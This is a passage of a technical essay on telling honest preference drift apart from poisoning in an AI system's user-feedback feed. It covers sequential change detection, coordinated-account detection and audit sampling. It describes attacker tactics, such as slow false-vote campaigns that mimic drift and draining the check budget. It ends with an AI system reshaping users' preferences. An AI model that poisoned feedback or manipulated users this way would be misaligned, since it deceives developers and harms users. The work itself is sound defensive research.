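where p is the new observation's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, and η is the size and direction of the bet. The allowance b covers sampling error in the fixed set, and κ is a scaling constant. The bet makes money on average only if the average rank moves away from ½ by more than b.

This allowance makes small shifts in yes/no votes hard to detect. With random tie-breaking, a rise from 50% to 58% moves the average rank only from 0.50 to 0.54. For 613 reference votes, a standard 90% confidence band gives b = 0.049, so the gambler would lose money even after the shift. The test would need more than about 940 reference votes to profit reliably from such a shift. Shaer and colleagues beat the standard version with about 500 reference examples, but they were detecting severely corrupted photographs. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*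 (2026) avoids the band by calculating the exact distribution the next rank would have, given the earlier ones, if nothing had changed. Its false-alarm guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets.

Late shifts cause another problem, because the gambler loses money on bets during a long quiet period and must then win it back. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) tested the method of Shaer and colleagues on simulated data. Its median delay grew from 24 observations when the shift came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. Their own method divides the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. After 8,000 clean photographs, it detected corrupted ones in a median of 51 observations, compared with 245 for the older method. Their own method still has a delay that grows with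 the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that no test with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid this.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), which uses sudden surges of negative reviews as an example, distinguishes between limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm and guaranteeing a minimum average time before one. The second standard suits a developer who can tolerate occasional false alarms and whose staff reset the monitor after each investigation.

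None of these tests separates new prompts from new judgments by itself. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) separates them with two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs, and the second tracks inputs and labels together. When the first detects a change, the second reweights the old data to match the new inputs. An alarm from the second monitor alone suggests that judgments have changed. If both raise an alarm, WATCH attributes it to an extreme change in inputs, so it could miss a change in judgment that happened at the same time, for example with a new release.

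WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations on three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed. An earlier sequential test, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data, and they report that the experiments are unaffected.

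The developer also needs monitors for the trusted votes to tell drift from poisoning, and these will be much slower. At 20,000 votes a week, 116 to 190 observations arrive in less than two hours, but at 100 trusted labels a week they take between one and two weeks. An eight-point shift in preference would probably take longer to detect in both streams. Until the trusted monitors have enough data, the developer may know that the feed has changed but not whether users' preferences have changed.

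## What timestamps add

While the trusted monitors collect labels, the developer can examine when each untrusted vote arrived. Weekly totals leave out most of this evidence. If the attacker in World B spreads the 3,200 false votes evenly over the week, every hour's share is close to 58%. If a script casts them all within ten hours, those hours have about four times the usual number of votes and a share of 88%, while the rest of the week stays at 50%.

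### Patterns of drift and attack

Preference drift is likely to spread gradually, respond to outside events and last. A coordinated attack is more likely to start on many accounts at once, come in bursts and fade when the campaign stops.

Attackers on social networks have often behaved this way. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) plotted a week of activity for 1,000 malicious Instagram accounts and 1,000 normal ones. The malicious accounts followed the same people in batches, with quiet periods in between, while the normal accounts showed little common pattern. The researchers suggest that money is part of the reason. Attackers pay for machines by use, and their customers order a set number of followers by a deadline. Someone poisoning a preference feed may also have a deadline if the developer retrains on a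 fixed schedule.

Each pattern has an obvious counterexample:

| Pattern | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The share jumps within hours | Attack | A news story or a redesigned screen affects many honest people at once |
| The share rises over months | Drift | An attacker adds a few accounts every week |
| Votes come in bursts | Attack | A vendor's raters all start work at nine |
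| The share falls back | The campaign ended | A fashion passed |
| The new share lasts | Drift | The attacker is still paying |

The survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) notes that trends and memes often synchronise people without any strategic intent. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts in politically sensitive settings often show bursts of activity during critical events. A news story could therefore prompt both honest change and an attack on the same afternoon.

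### Finding when the share changed

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Each vote adds the logarithm of how much more likely that vote is after the change than before it. For a rise from 50% to 58%, a vote for the shorter answer adds ln(0.58/0.50) = 0.148, and a vote for the longer one adds ln(0.42/0.50) = −0.174. The total never goes below zero:

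Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of vote n).

The average score is −0.013 before the rise, so the total keeps returning to zero, but it is +0.013 afterwards and the total climbs. The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. With h = 9.5, the standard approximations give one false alarm per million votes and an average delay of 660 votes after a real rise. At 20,000 votes a week, that is about one false alarm a year and an average delay of less than six hours.

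The same method works on trusted votes, but more slowly. At 100 votes a week, a threshold of about 4.3 also gives one false alarm a year, and the average delay is about 260 votes, or two and a half weeks. Both calculations assume that the developer knows the old share exactly and has guessed the new one correctly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) explains that, under those conditions, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay.

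CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, because its running total last left zero at about that time. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, give the best achievable error in this estimate as roughly σ²/κ² observations, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation and κ is the size of the jump. Here, that is 0.25/0.0064, or 39 votes, which arrive in 20 minutes. The formula leaves out a constant, and daily cycles in who votes will add error, but the developer should still be able to compare the estimated time with the hour of a release or redesign.

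The date of the alarm means much less if the rise is gradual. When the share climbs by one point a week for eight weeks, the alarm typically comes in the third week, although nothing special happened then. If the pooled votes follow the same path in World A and World B, the alarm doesn't help distinguish them.

A slow attacker can delay the alarm. The delay normally grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, but Ramtin and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the developer's false-alarm limit can choose a change so small that the delay grows in proportion to that time. With one false alarm per million votes, such a change would be around a tenth of a percentage point, too small to do much harm.

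Small steps add up to a large change, so the developer should keep comparing the feed with a fixed baseline. The patient attacker who adds another 320 false votes each week moves the share by 0.8 points a week. That is less than two standard errors of the week-to-week difference, but after ten weeks the share is eight points above the original baseline. A slow attack therefore becomes easy to notice eventually, and its main advantage for the attacker is that it looks like drift.

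### Change points when some votes are false

CUSUM estimates when the pooled votes changed, but the developer wants to know whether honest preferences changed. Li and Yu study this problem for an attacker who can draw false data from a different distribution at each moment, as long as the share of false data never exceeds ε. They say the attacker can hide a real change, create an apparent one, or make the estimated date of a change less accurate.

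Li and Yu demonstrate this on daily air-pollution readings from Beijing between 2017 and 2021, adding false data to create an apparent change in January 2020. An existing method designed to resist outliers found two changes in the original data but only the fake one in the altered data. Their method found the original two in both versions.

An attacker who is already present needs fewer false votes to create a change. Suppose honest raters choose the shorter answer 54.3% of the time throughout, and 8% of votes are always false. If the false votes all favour the longer answer, the pooled share choosing the shorter answer is 50%. When they switch to the shorter answer, it rises to 58%. This takes 1,600 false votes a week, half as many as an attacker would need to create the same rise in a previously clean feed. An attacker who switches the other way can hide an honest rise of up to ε/(1 − ε),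 where ε is the share of votes that are false.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, work out how quickly any method can detect an honest change under this kind of attack. The answer depends on the honest jump κ and the cap on contamination ε. For data with thin tails, such as votes coded 0 and 1, reliable detection is impossible when κ is below roughly

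ε√ln(1/ε).

Their own detector has a guarantee once κ exceeds roughly ε(ln(1/ε))^1.5, so the two limits differ by a logarithmic factor. Neither formula specifies its constants. Setting them to 1 gives these values, next to the exact limit for yes/no votes:

| Cap on false votes (ε) | Honest shift an attacker can hide in yes/no votes | Theory: detection impossible below | Theory: guarantee starts above |
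|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 2.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 4% | 4.2 points | 7.2 points | 23.1 points |
| 8% | 8.7 points | 12.7 points | 32.1 points |
| 16% | 19.0 points | 21.7 points | no guarantee |

The theoretical limits are higher because they cover many kinds of data besides votes. Only how they grow with ε is meaningful, since the constants could be much larger or smaller than 1. The last row has no guarantee because the proof requires ε to be below 9%. Li and Yu assumed only that the honest data have finite variance, so their earlier limit was about σ√ε, which is five points at ε = 1%.

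For a moderate jump above the limit, the detection delay is on the order of

log(Δ/α)/κ²,

where Δ is the number of observations before the change and α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the change comes after ten weeks, Δ is 200,000. With α = 5% and an honest jump of eight points, the formula gives about 2,400 votes, or 20 hours of the feed, times an unknown constant. A four-point jump takes four times as long. Contamination does not appear in this formula, so once a change is large enough to detect, false votes have little effect on the order of the delay. Tang and colleagues find two further regimes for jumps larger than about 1, but a share of votes can't move that far.

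The detector also needs enough votes from before the change to establish a baseline. Tang and colleagues show that detection fails if the size of the change, κ, is below about 1/√Δ, where Δ is the number of votes before the change. An eight-point jump therefore needs at least 156 earlier votes, again ignoring constants.

These results are of limited help with votes. The detectors work by limiting the influence of extreme values, but a false vote is a 0 or a 1 like any other, so it doesn't stand out as extreme. The developer must also supply ε. Tang and colleagues set it to 10% in their simulations of a single stream and drew the false values from a wide bell curve, so they did not test an attacker who tries to imitate or hide a change.

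For a simple share, the developer can still use the earlier bounds, which say that if the pooled share moved by more than ε, honest preferences must have changed. The cap has to hold at every moment, not just on average. In the ten-hour burst described at the start of this section, 76% of the votes were false, compared with 16% for the whole week.

Bhatt, Fang and Li (2022), in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination*, relax a different assumption by allowing observations to depend on one another, as repeated votes from one person do. They still assume that the share of false data stays below a limit in every sufficiently long run, and that no attacker uses knowledge of the whole dataset to hide a change.

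### When individual raters change

Different histories can produce the same pooled curve. Suppose 2,000 raters each vote ten times a week, and 320 of them go from choosing the shorter answer half the time to always choosing it. In one case, 40 raters switch each week for eight weeks. In another, all 320 start changing in the same week, and each moves steadily from 50% to 100% over eight weeks. In both cases, the pooled share of votes for the shorter answer rises by one percentage point a week. The staggered switches look like a habit spreading among people, while 320 accounts changing at the same rate look like they are run by a program.

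A developer can date a change quite precisely if the rater goes from choosing the shorter answer half the time to always choosing it. Because half the earlier votes went to the longer answer, the run of votes for the shorter one appears to start, on average, only one vote too early, or about 17 hours at ten votes a week. For a rater who moves only from 50% to 58%, the expected error is again about 39 votes, or four weeks of voting. Dating individual raters' changes is therefore useful only if some raters change a lot.

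How much an individual changes is weak evidence by itself. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 people and found that both groups changed their actions over time by similar amounts. The bots may differ from people in how closely they resemble one another.

### Detecting accounts that act together

Facebook developed two early systems for finding such groups. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for accounts that "Liked" the same Pages at about the same times. It treats a group as suspicious if at least n accounts Liked the same m Pages and the Likes for each Page all fell within a set period. This period can start at a different time for each Page, so waiting a few months between Pages doesn't help the attacker. In practice, the method allows each account to miss some of the Pages.

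Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all 22 involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts, while 13 involved malicious browser extensions and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or tricking users. Checking whether a real person owned each account would have missed most of these groups.

CopyCatch also forces attackers to slow down. Beutel and colleagues give an example with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could have all of them Like the first four Pages. After that, fewer than 20 could Like any further Page within a week, or about three a day.

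Its successor, SynchroTrap, covered more kinds of activity, including logins and photo uploads. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object or internet address and happen within a set time, such as an hour. It then measures what fraction of two accounts' actions match over a week and groups accounts for which that fraction is high. In August 2013 it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team checked random samples of these accounts and judged 99% to 100% of them malicious, depending on the type of activity.

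Those figures cover only the accounts SynchroTrap flagged, so they don't show how many it missed. Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid false alarms. In the running example, an attacker who casts 20 votes from each account needs only 160 accounts, so SynchroTrap would miss the whole campaign under this rule.

SynchroTrap also has a weak guarantee against slow attacks. Cao, Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection. The limit is the number of ways to choose w/2 items from w, where w is the number of time windows. With hourly windows over one week, w is 168 and the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts.

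These methods have less evidence to use in a preference feed. Facebook users choose which Pages to Like, but a developer can assign pairs to raters at random, and then two accounts judging the same pair is little evidence of coordination. An attacker promoting brevity can also use any pair, and so can spread 3,200 false votes across 3,200 different pairs without exceeding a limit on any of them. The developer can still compare when accounts are active, which addresses they use and when their votes begin to change.

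### Honest people who look coordinated

Recent studies show that these comparisons easily produce false alarms. One difficulty is choosing a time window. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou et al., 2026) reports that researchers have used windows from seconds to weeks, with no consensus. Short windows suit tightly controlled accounts, while longer ones can catch looser coordination but also match more actions by unrelated people.

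Very active accounts resemble each other by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compared the hashtags that pairs of accounts used. Two pairs had a similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fixed cut-off would treat them the same. But chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

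Even with this correction, the results varied widely. Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine known influence operations. The best version averaged an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75. It scored at least 0.97 on operations linked to Cuba and Venezuela, but 0.34 on one linked to Iran, meaning it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

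Shared reactions to events are harder to allow for. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) studied 26 known operations and several types of activity, such as sharing links. It measured whether pairs of accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain. With a model of chance that ignored daily routines and popular posts, detection was easy in 84% of cases, according to the paper's theory. With a model that allowed for many people reacting to the same item at once, this fell to 36%. Part of the drop comes from gaps in the data, because many items had only two users in the sample, and pairs like these can't look suspicious under the stricter model.

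The researchers also found unusually dense groups of accounts in almost every case, whether or not the groups matched the known operation. When they combined all types of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the model of chance, although they had given the method the right number of accounts to look for.

Facebook's figures are probably much better because it used strict thresholds and focused on large groups. A developer could do the same and accept missing more attacks. The developer could also measure how closely honest raters synchronise during an ordinary news event or release, and treat a group as suspicious only if it is much more synchronised than that.

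### Recording the right time

A vote has at least two times: when the person made the judgment and when the developer's server received it. The two are usually seconds apart in an app with a working connection. But a phone may store votes while it is offline, and a vendor may deliver a month's work in one file.

Suppose the share of a vendor's votes that favour one type of response rises steadily from 50% to 58% over four weeks, and the vendor sends all the votes at the end. The share was 50% in last month's file and averages 54% in this month's. If the votes are dated by when they arrived, thousands of votes with a new preference appear in the same second, so gradual, honest change looks like a synchronised attack.

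The rater or vendor controls the clock on the rater's device, so its timestamps can't be relied on to fix this. An attacker could backdate a burst of feedback to spread it over a month, or move its start to the day of a product release.

The developer can limit such tampering by having its own server record when it sends each pair and receives the vote. The judgment must have happened between those times. A claimed judgment time before the pair was sent is wrong, whether because of a faulty clock or a forged record. The gap between sending and receiving also helps expose scripts. Most people need more than two minutes to read two 300-word answers, so a vote after three seconds came from a person or script that did not read them.

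If a vendor downloads 5,000 pairs on Monday and returns them all a week later, the developer can tell from the server's records only that each judgment was made during that week. Any change point in those votes is uncertain by up to a week, even if the CUSUM calculation looks more precise. Sending pairs one at a time through the developer's server removes most of this uncertainty.

An attacker with access to the stored votes may also be able to change their times. To detect this, the server can store a cryptographic hash of each hour's log on a separate system. The hash is a short code that changes if the log changes. It protects the log only after the hash is stored, so it can't correct a false time that a vendor supplied.

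## Spending a limited verification budget

Timestamps and account records can help identify suspicious votes among the 20,000 that arrive each week, but somebody still has to check them. Suppose trusted people have time for 600 checks, about as many as one wave of the differential shift test needs. Which votes they should check depends on what the developer wants to find out.

### What a check can establish

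A trusted person can judge the same pair again without seeing the original vote, but if this honest person's preference differs from that vote, the difference may only reflect taste. Liu and colleagues model an honest vote as a random draw from the population's preferences. Under this model, two honest people disagree 49% of the time on a pair that splits the population 58% to 42%, so disagreement on such a pair is almost no evidence of a false vote. They disagree only 4% of the time when the split is 98% to 2%.

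This is a reason to check clear-cut pairs first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, describes annotators who prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. The remaining pairs are good for catching errors but reveal little about drift, which shows up first where opinion is closely divided.

Contacting the rater can show whether the account's owner cast the vote. That would expose hijacked accounts, which were behind many of the groups Facebook investigated. But an attacker who owns the account will confirm every vote, and honest people often give a different answer a few days later.

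Software can compare all 20,000 stored votes with the server's original log, so looking for altered votes doesn't require any of the 600 checks. The comparison can't show whether a vote was sincere.

### Different goals need different samples

Suppose people mostly agree which answer in each pair is better, so trusted people disagree with only 5% of honest votes. An attacker who always picks the shorter answer would disagree with trusted people about half the time. New accounts supply 16% of the votes, and returning accounts supply the other 84%. The developer suspects the new accounts, and so expects trusted people to disagree with 50% of their votes and 5% of the votes from returning accounts.

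To estimate the overall disagreement rate, the developer should give each group checks in proportion to its share of the feed times the standard deviation of one check (Neyman allocation). For a yes/no result with probability d, the standard deviation is √(d(1 − d)), which is 0.218 for returning accounts and 0.5 for new ones. Multiplying by each group's share gives 0.183 and 0.080, so about 418 of the 600 checks go to returning accounts and 182 to new ones.

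The estimate then has a standard error of 1.07 points. Allocating the checks in proportion to each group's share gives 1.15, and simple random sampling gives 1.34. A simple random sample would need about 930 checks to match the best split.

Most of the gain comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size. In a similar problem, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated a language model's accuracy on a large exam by checking 200 answers, grouped by how confident the model had been. Checking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points. Proportional sampling cut this to 2.46, and the ideal Neyman allocation reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41.

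Other goals call for very different splits:

| Goal | Returning accounts | New accounts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall disagreement rate | 418 | 182 | Standard error of 1.07 points |
| Measure the gap between the two groups | 182 | 418 | Standard error of 2.9 points |
| Find as many disputed votes as possible | 0 | 600 | About 300 disputed votes |

Measuring the gap helps distinguish between causes because it tests whether the new accounts really vote differently. The sample that best estimates the overall rate would estimate the gap with a standard error of 3.9 points. A sample chosen only to find disputed votes can't estimate the gap or the overall rate because it contains no returning accounts.

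Even a precise disagreement rate is not a contamination rate. If trusted people disagree with a share a of honest votes and a share b of false ones, then the overall disagreement rate is d = (1 − ε)a + εb, and therefore

ε = (d − a)/(b − a).

Here d is 12.2%, which gives ε = 16% with a standard error of about 2.4 points if a and b are known. But if tastes vary so much that trusted people disagree with 30% of honest votes, the denominator shrinks from 45 points to 20, and the standard error grows to about 9.5 points. With 600 checks, the developer could then hardly distinguish 16% contamination from none. The developer can estimate a by having two trusted people judge some of the same pairs.

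Some checks also take longer than others. If each check on a new account involves contacting the rater and takes four times as long, the same working time is best spent on about 320 returning and 70 new accounts. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Labels or Preferences?*, where their method learns how to divide a fixed annotation budget between ground-truth labels and pairwise preferences.

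A developer may care most about limiting the damage to training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others in its group. A weak checker wrongly passes some answers, and a stronger checker can examine only a few. Under restrictive assumptions, the paper proves that the best use of the stronger checker is to prioritise groups in which few answers passed. Auditing only part of a group could do better in theory but did worse in real training.

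### Correcting the whole feed with a few checks

The 600 checks can also correct an estimate that uses all 20,000 votes, through prediction-powered inference. This is the method, mentioned earlier, that removes the feed's bias by using trusted labels on a random sample of items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as

estimate = (average of f over all items) − (average of f − Y over labelled items).

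f can be any prediction of the trusted label Y. In the preference feed, f is the untrusted vote and Y is the trusted one, each coded 1 for the shorter answer and 0 for the longer. With n labelled items and N predictions, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N) on each side of the estimate. Since N is large, the precision depends mainly on how much the errors, f − Y, vary.

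**Active statistical inference** lets some items have a higher chance of a check than others. The estimator, from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, is

estimate = (1/N) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ)].

Here Xᵢ is what the developer knows about item i before any check, π(Xᵢ) is the probability that the item is checked, and ξᵢ is 1 if it is checked and 0 if not. Dividing by π makes each checked item represent similar unchecked ones. If votes from new accounts have a 7% chance of being checked, an error found in one of them counts about 14 times. The estimate is unbiased under any rule that gives every item some chance of being checked. If every item has the same chance, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

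The variance is

(1/N) × [Var(Y) + E((Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))],

which is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, √E[(Y − f)² | X]. With a vote as the prediction, (Y − f)² is 1 if the trusted person disagrees and 0 otherwise. The best chances are therefore proportional to √0.05 and √0.50, which puts about 374 checks on returning accounts and 226 on new ones. This differs from the earlier split because the developer is now estimating the trusted share for the shorter answer, not the disagreement rate.

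Zrnic and Candès report that, to estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging in a 2020 survey, their method needed over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. Most of the reduction therefore came from having good predictions rather than from choosing which labels to collect. That choice mattered more in a study of age and income in census data, where their method needed over 60% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference.

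The gains in the running example would be similar if the 5% and 50% figures are right. With 600 checks, the standard error of the trusted share is 2.04 points without the feed, 1.45 with prediction-powered inference and 1.25 with active inference. Without the feed, reaching 1.25 points would take about 1,590 trusted labels.

These gains disappear if honest people often disagree. At 30% disagreement with honest votes, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is worse than the 2.04 from ignoring the feed. The usual remedy is to multiply every prediction by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased and that a suitable one keeps its variance no higher than using human labels alone. In this example, the best λ lowers the standard error to about 1.9 points, a small improvement over ignoring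 the feed.

Using a language model to check answers rarely reduced the need for human labels when Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model that answered exam questions and another that judged the answers. Human labels were still needed because trusted people had to measure how often each judge wrongly accepted or rejected an answer. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and none did on a second exam with images. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. The model it judged was usually correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything.

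### When the developer looks in the wrong place

Active inference depends on a good guess about where the errors are. Suppose the attacker has bought old accounts, and all 3,200 false votes come from returning users. The overall disagreement rate is still 12.2%, but it is now 13.6% among returning accounts and 5% among new ones. The developer, who still suspects the new accounts, gets these standard errors for the trusted share:

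| How the developer chooses 600 votes | False votes from new accounts | False votes from returning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every vote | 1.45 points | 1.45 points |
| Half uniform, half by suspicion | 1.29 points | 1.52 points |
| Entirely by suspicion | 1.25 points | 1.64 points |

Mixing in uniform sampling gives up little when the guess is right and limits the loss when it is wrong. Zrnic and Candès use an even mixture by default when they update their predictions during data collection. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, instead choose the mixture from early labels, allowing for errors in their estimate of where the predictions fail. In large samples, a well-estimated mixture is never worse than uniform or active sampling alone. On survey data with a poorly trained model, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling,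 and the mixture beat both.

Error rates are harder to estimate when errors are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the rate of card fraud among 142,404 transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. When they checked 2.5% of the transactions, 95% confidence intervals from uniform sampling contained the true rate 92% of the time. For three methods that let a model guide the checks, this fell to between 63% and 82%. The researchers suspect that rarity was the main cause and that guided checking made it worse, because the model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A sample that misses such cases makes the estimate too low and its confidence interval too narrow.

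On seven other datasets, the intervals were reliable, but Wu and colleagues' adaptive method beat uniform sampling on only five and prediction-powered inference on only four. Updating the model after each label helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

### Cleaning labels

A developer who wants better training data cares about correcting individual votes. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank items by

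score = −ln(probability the model gives to the current label) − (entropy of the model's prediction).

One way to rank labels for checking is to take the cross-entropy between the label and a model's prediction, then subtract the entropy of the prediction. The first term is high when the model gave the label a low probability. Subtracting the second lowers the priority of ambiguous items, which take many opinions to settle. If a model gives the longer of two answers a 95% chance of winning, a vote for the shorter one scores 2.8. If the model is evenly split, either vote scores zero. In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, this ranking corrected labels up to four times as effectively as random selection.

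Images have a right answer more often than preferences do. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, groups them by whether they identify unreliable votes with a language model's judgment, a reward model's score or a simple rule. A judge or reward model trained on last year's tastes would flag honest votes for shorter answers, just as an outdated anchor would. These mistakes only waste effort if trusted people with current tastes check the flagged votes, but they do real harm if software changes the votes automatically. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with labels from a language model, sends doubtful ones to people, and flips the ones that look most clearly wrong without human review. Flipping human votes this way could erase real changes in preference.

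Cleaning also needs many more checks than measurement. In the running example, about 2,440 votes a week differ from the trusted answer, so 600 checks would correct only a quarter of them even with perfect targeting. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends estimating the error rate first, allowing one human check per expected error, and adding a buffer for errors the targeting misses. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in the trained model's performance on four of six datasets.

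### Stopping early

The developer may not need all 600 checks to choose between two very different explanations. Suppose trusted people disagree with either 5% or 50% of votes from new accounts, with no other possibilities. A sequential test adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to a running total for each disagreement and ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64 for each agreement. Stopping when the total reaches 4.6 or −4.6 keeps the chance of choosing the wrong rate to about 1%, whichever rate is true. The test takes fewer than a dozen checks on average, or about 55 if honest disagreement is 30% instead of 5%.

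Honest newcomers with different tastes could also produce a high rate, so the checkers should come from the same population as the newcomers.

Estimating a rate takes more human checks if the developer wants to be free to stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that remain valid however often the developer looks at the results. The method uses language models' judgments to direct human checks toward items where human answers are hardest to predict, but gives every item a minimum chance of being checked.

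On data from Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 384 labels if the developer fixes the number in advance and checks the result only once. Gao and colleagues also assume that the distribution of items and labels stays fixed, so a developer should apply their method to one week's votes in random order, not to a stream in which preferences may be changing.

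### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker can exploit any predictable way of choosing which votes to check. If the developer checks the votes with the highest cleaning scores, the attacker can cast 600 absurd votes on simple sums to use up the week's budget. The attacker can then cast the 3,200 votes for brevity on evenly matched pairs, where their scores are near zero. If the developer concentrates on new accounts, the attacker can buy old ones. A developer who used all 600 checks on new accounts would then find about 30 disputed votes, all of them honest.

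Keeping the rule for choosing what to verify secret is a weak defence. *Audit Games* (2013) assumes that the adversary learns the rule and responds as well as possible, so the defender should choose a rule that works even when it is public. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends this model to several inspectors with limited capacity. In both models, the defender can announce the probability of checking each target and still choose the targets at random.

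*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out such probabilities for people who may lie to obtain a benefit. Lies that gain more need more frequent audits, so that no lie has a higher expected gain than another. To remove the profit, the chance of an audit must be at least the gain from the lie divided by the penalty. Suppose a false vote is worth 4 cents to an attacker on medical questions and 1 cent elsewhere, and an attacker who is caught loses an account worth 50 cents. Checking 8% of medical votes and 2% of the rest then removes the profit. If medical questions make up 5% of the feed, this takes 460 checks a week. If accounts are worth only 10 cents, it takes 2,300.

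Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie, but a single re-judgment can miss one. They also find no advantage in waiting to see the reports before setting the audit probabilities. That result holds only if no one person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with 16% of the votes.

**A random reserve** protects against attackers who avoid the kinds of votes that usually get checked. After the votes arrive, the developer sets aside, say, 120 of the 600 checks for votes drawn at random from the whole feed, regardless of suspicion score. About 101 of these votes will come from returning accounts. If the developer investigates whenever trusted people disagree with ten or more of those returning-account votes, there will be a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, and the attack from old accounts will trigger an investigation 89%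 of the time.

The reserve doesn't hurt the estimate of the disagreement rate, because the developer can choose the other 480 checks to bring the totals back to 418 and 182. But if the goal is to find disputed votes among new accounts, the reserve lowers the expected number found from 300 to about 250. If checks involve contacting people, keeping the reserve also means bothering more honest raters.

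The US Internal Revenue Service makes a similar trade-off. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the agency audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate non-compliance, and separately audits returns it suspects. The random audits also supply training data for a model that helps choose which returns to target. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas of known non-compliance.

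A reserve of 120 random checks is too small to reliably find a rare attack. If an attacker casts only 30 false votes a week, all on one sensitive topic, the checks have about a one in six chance of including any of them. The developer would need to give that topic its own share of the budget.

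## Checking whether the AI system changed the preferences

When an AI system changes its users' preferences, there are no false votes for a developer to find. If a release that gives shorter answers has changed users' tastes, and the trusted raters use the assistant too, their preferences change as well. The share choosing the shorter answer then rises by eight points in both the feed and the panel, so the differential shift test shows no divergence and the developer mistakes the change for ordinary drift.

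A panel of people who have never used the assistant causes the opposite mistake. Their preferences stay put while the feed moves, so the same test suggests poisoning. The developer needs both kinds of trusted people:

| Cause of an eight-point rise in the feed | Trusted people who use the assistant | Trusted people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 8 points | 8 points |
| Poisoning | 0 | 0 |
| AI-induced preference change | 8 points | 0 |

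### Why training can reward influence

Bob, the user whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist because his later ratings outweigh his first bad one, comes from a formal model by Carroll and colleagues. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one fixed reward function. The new model adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule

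T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can therefore change how the person scores its later actions.

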